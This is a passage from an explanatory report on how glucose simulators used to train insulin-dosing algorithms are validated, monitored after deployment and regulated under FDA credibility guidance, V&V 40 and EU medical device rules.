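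Trials can also test the simulator's forecasts directly. Before each dose, the system could store its predictions for the recommended dose and a few alternatives. If the doctor chose one of the alternatives, researchers could compare the prediction for that dose with the actual result. Doctors' reasons for changing a dose would still cause confounding, but researchers could avoid it by getting the patient's consent to choose randomly between two doses the doctor considered equally acceptable.

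Suppose the two doses differ by 1 unit, which lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL, but the simulator predicts a fall of 15 mg/dL. If other factors add variation with a standard deviation of 48 mg/dL, researchers could estimate the effect from 400 such choices with a standard error of about 4.8 mg/dL. That would be precise enough to detect the simulator's error without giving anyone a dose that their doctor thought unsafe.

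### Monitoring after deployment

Routine use could provide the thousands of patients needed to detect rare harms, but a hospital would have to count everyone who used the system, not just those who had a problem, and check them all for low blood glucose in the same way. Occasional finger-prick tests can miss an overnight low, so a ward without continuous sensors may seem safer than it is.

Monitoring could also reveal when a simulator stops being accurate. Wang and colleagues, for instance, developed RL-DITR in a setting with uniform hospital meals. If a hospital changed its menu or started treating patients who take glucocorticoids, the average forecast error might move away from zero before any patient had a severe low. Staff would need to decide in advance how large a change should make them suspend the recommendations. They should also check the errors on low readings separately.

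The share of recommendations that doctors adopt is useful but hard to interpret. A sudden fall may mean that doctors have noticed a fault, while a rate near 100% may mean either that the advice is excellent or that doctors no longer check it carefully. It would help to record the reason for each rejection, and to have doctors review simulated cases in which some of the recommended doses are deliberately wrong.

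Without a control group, monitoring can't easily show that a system improves treatment. Doctors may reject its advice mainly for patients who are difficult to treat, which would make the accepted doses look better than the rejected ones. A hospital could reduce this problem by introducing the system on different wards in a random order and including all patients on each ward in the comparison, whether or not their doctors followed the advice.

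## What published systems were tested on and what regulators ask for

Few published systems have been through most of the tests described so far. *Digital Twin Applications in Diabetes Management*, the 2026 scoping review, covers 28 studies published up to April 2025 and counts how their developers validated them:

| Kind of validation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Accuracy metrics, statistical tests or cross-validation | 21 |
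| Retrospective validation on past records | 10 |
| Simulation testing | 9 |
| Clinical trials | 4 |
| Real-world validation | 4 |
| Expert review | 2 |

The counts add up to 50 rather than 28 because many studies fall into more than one category. Two studies appear under both clinical trials and real-world validation, so only six of the 28 had either.

These numbers are approximate because the review seems to have misclassified some studies. It lists one paper under retrospective validation but not under clinical trials, although the paper's title describes a one-year randomised controlled study. It also lists ReplayBG among the systems for type 2 diabetes, although its developers built it for type 1.

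The review also mixes simulated and real outcomes. One of its examples of clinically meaningful improvement is an exercise adviser for type 1 diabetes that raised time in range from 80.2% to 92.3% during aerobic exercise and cut time in low glucose from 15.1% to 5.1%. Sun and colleagues list what appears to be the same system as tested only on virtual patients, so the figures may be correct but describe a simulator's response to the advice.

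None of the categories shows whether developers changed the insulin input and checked the response. A dose-response audit and an ordinary RMSE could both count as accuracy metrics. Only two of the 28 studies used reinforcement learning, so the review is better evidence about digital twins in general than about simulators for training policies.

An earlier, narrower review, *Digital Twins in Type 1 Diabetes* (Cappon and Facchinetti, 2024), found 220 publications up to March 2024 and judged eight methods eligible. All eight model only how glucose and insulin interact. That may be enough for choosing a mealtime dose on an ordinary day, but these models can represent an infection only indirectly, for example as a change in insulin sensitivity. Cappon and Facchinetti also helped develop ReplayBG, a method in the field they were reviewing.

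### Checks beyond accuracy

*Validating medical digital twins for clinical decision support*, a perspective article from August 2026, contains no new data. It brings together checks from forecasting, causal inference and control engineering, and argues that a twin used to compare treatments needs all of them:

- whether the measurements reflect the patient's real state, even with missing or biased readings
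- whether the model reproduces delays, recovery and other changes over time
- whether its stated probabilities match how often events happen
- whether its predictions for other treatments agree with known causal effects
- whether the decisions it leads to are good for patients

A simulator can easily pass the third check, calibration, on average but fail it in the cases that matter. Suppose a simulator predicts, for each of 1,000 nights, a glucose level that the patient has a 5% chance of falling below. Glucose falls below that level on 45 of the 960 nights after usual doses (4.7%) and on 12 of the 40 nights after unusually large doses (30%). The overall rate of 5.7% is close to the predicted 5%, but the simulator greatly underestimates the risk after large doses. The article therefore calls for calibration across patient groups, horizons and treatments.

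It also asks developers to test how a twin updates itself. If a faulty sensor reads too low for a week, a twin that keeps refitting to those readings may raise its estimate of the patient's insulin sensitivity. Its forecasts can still match the faulty readings while its model of the patient becomes less accurate.

The article proposes that every twin come with a short validation statement, like the stated operating range of a measuring instrument. For Wang and colleagues' patient model, it might read: tested on hospital patients with type 2 diabetes who ate uniform meals; predicts glucose up to a day ahead, with a mean absolute error of about 40 mg/dL; tested only for doses that doctors gave; not for patients who use a pump or take glucocorticoids. The third clause conflicts with the model's purpose, because training a policy means trying doses that doctors didn't give. The statement would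 make clear that the model is untested for those doses, but the article doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough to validate it for them.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard that sets out a procedure for deciding how much evidence a computational model of a medical device needs. The FDA's final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), builds on this standard.

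The FDA's 2024 webinar of the same title explains the procedure in nine steps. The developer first states the question that the model will help to answer, then the context of use, which is the model's exact role in answering it. The third step is to assess model risk, the possibility that the model contributes to a wrong decision that harms someone. It has two parts:

- model influence, or how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence
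- decision consequence, or how likely and how severe the harm from a wrong decision would be

The second part, decision consequence, depends only on the question. An insulin overdose is just as dangerous however accurate the simulator is, so the developer can't cite accuracy to claim a low decision consequence.

In the next three steps, the developer chooses the evidence to collect, sets a level of rigour for each kind and argues that the plan is sufficient. The FDA recommends asking for its feedback at this point. The developer then carries out the plan, judges whether the results support the intended use and writes a report.

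The guidance separates verification, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks the equations against real observations. Verification needs no patient data. Suppose glucose is 100 mg/dL above its resting level and returns at a rate of 2% of the remaining gap per minute. The exact gap after 30 minutes is 54.9 mg/dL. A program that calculates the change in six five-minute steps gets 53.1, while one that takes a single 30-minute step gets 40. The second program has a large numerical error even if the equation describes the patient perfectly.

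In the webinar's slides, Pathmanathan (2024) lists eight unranked kinds of evidence, including calibration to data, tests against animal or human data, and comparison of a virtual population with a real one. V&V 40 was based on the implicit assumption that developers would validate their models with laboratory bench tests, which suit a metal implant better than a patient's response to insulin. The FDA's wider list is therefore more useful for glucose simulators. Population comparisons can still hide large errors for individuals, as they did for Resalat and colleagues.

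Neither document sets a pass mark. One FDA panellist said in the webinar that V&V 40 does not assign a number to a model's overall credibility and that the decision often depends on justification. This flexibility lets one framework cover both bone screws and insulin pumps, but it also means two reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same glucose simulator.

### One glucose simulator in three uses

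The ratings below are one reasonable way to apply the framework to the simulator from the earlier example, which predicts that a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 25 mg/dL when the real fall is 40 mg/dL.

| Use | Model influence | Decision consequence | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching students how meals and insulin interact | High | Low | Correct directions and plausible timing |
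| Screening policies before further tests | Medium | Medium | Correct response across all doses the policies try, and a reliable ranking of policies |
| Setting doses without review | High | High | Correct size and timing of the response in each patient group, plus clinical trials and monitoring |

The simulator may be good enough for teaching. Students can see that a late bolus lets glucose rise further after a meal, and the curve has the right shape even though the insulin effect is too weak. Nobody injects insulin based on what it shows. The decision consequence is greater if a patient uses the same program to choose a correction dose, because the result will be the overdose calculated earlier.

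When a simulator is used to screen policies, the risk depends on the tests that follow. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate policies, five of them dangerous, and the simulator wrongly passes two of the five. If a second, independent test catches 90% of dangerous policies, an average of 0.2 dangerous policies will reach a clinical trial. If the second test uses a simulator fitted to the same records that also underestimates insulin's effect, it may catch neither. Calling the first simulator's influence "medium" is justified only if the second test can find its mistakes. Underestimating insulin's effect also biases the ranking towards policies that give large doses.

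For setting doses, both ratings are high, so the evidence should be at the most rigorous level. In the FDA's example, a developer grades the number of test samples as one, several, or enough to be statistically relevant. For severe hypoglycaemia, the RL-DITR trial's 16 patients would count as "several", because ruling out a 1% risk takes about 300 patients without an event.

The FDA rates a model's influence lower when a clinician is meant to weigh the device's output against other information. But in the trial by Ying and colleagues, doctors adopted 98.9% of the recommendations. If doctors accept nearly every recommendation, a cautious developer should rate the influence as high unless there is evidence that doctors would notice a dangerous dose.

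### US rules for dosing software

The first legal question is whether a dosing program counts as a medical device. In 2016 the US Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that one criterion excludes software from the exemption if it analyses a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system. AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* says another requires that the clinician can review the reasoning behind a recommendation and does not have to rely on the software alone.

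The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026. AGG reports that repeated or sequential measurements now count as a pattern, but a single reading does not. Software that calculates doses from a series of continuous glucose monitor readings would therefore probably be a device, even if a doctor approved every dose. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) adds that the agency's device policies still apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers.

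Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA has loosened its rules and will not enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This would not exempt a dosing program that reads a glucose trace, although such programs usually output one number, because it would still fail the criterion on patterns. Nearby doses are also often just as appropriate as the one recommended.

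Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the day after the revision, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Developers of dosing software still have to show that a device is safe and effective, but they now have less FDA guidance on how to do so.

The FDA's main guidance on AI-enabled devices was also still a draft in October 2026. The draft, published in January 2025, covers marketing applications and the management of a device over its lifetime. The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027.

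### European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm its information could lead to. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa, but it moves to class III, the highest, if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. An insulin overdose can cause either, so dosing software may need the strictest review. This criterion resembles decision consequence in V&V 40, but software stays in the same class even if it has little influence on the final decision.

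The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act adds requirements for AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment, including requirements on training data, documentation and human oversight. These were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to a year.

### A simulator used only in training

If the simulator stays with the developer after training, the trained policy is part of the product but the simulator isn't. The rules on decision-support software depend on what the policy does, so a policy that reads a glucose trace is in the same legal position whether it learned from a simulator or from doctors' records.

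The simulator can still come under review in other ways. The FDA's abstract of its credibility guidance includes models that influence algorithms in device software, which fits a simulator used for training. But the guidance covers only models based on physics, physiology or other first principles, so it applies to a mechanistic simulator and to the equations in a hybrid one, and excludes a purely neural simulator. For hybrids, the FDA suggests assessing the two parts separately as far as possible and asking for advice early. Separate assessment could miss errors that arise from combining the parts, for example if the neural part cancels the insulin effect in the equations.

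A neural simulator can therefore fall outside the FDA's most detailed framework for judging simulators, even though it is more likely than a mechanistic one to get the direction of insulin's effect wrong. The framework's reasoning would apply equally well to neural simulators. The agency has already used the same two-part risk assessment for AI models in a January 2025 draft guidance on drug development (Faegre Drinker, 2025), but that draft doesn't cover devices.

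The unfinished guidance on AI-enabled devices is more relevant to a neural simulator because it covers how developers build and test the model inside a device. The EU AI Act's requirements for training data and technical documentation could also extend to simulated patients, since a policy's interactions with a simulator are part of its training.

If a developer improves the simulator after the product is on sale and trains a new policy on it, patients may receive different doses. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how developers can describe such changes in a plan that the agency reviews before they are made. For a dosing policy, a sensible plan would require the developer to repeat the dose-response audit on every new simulator and compare the old and new policies' doses for the same patients before release.
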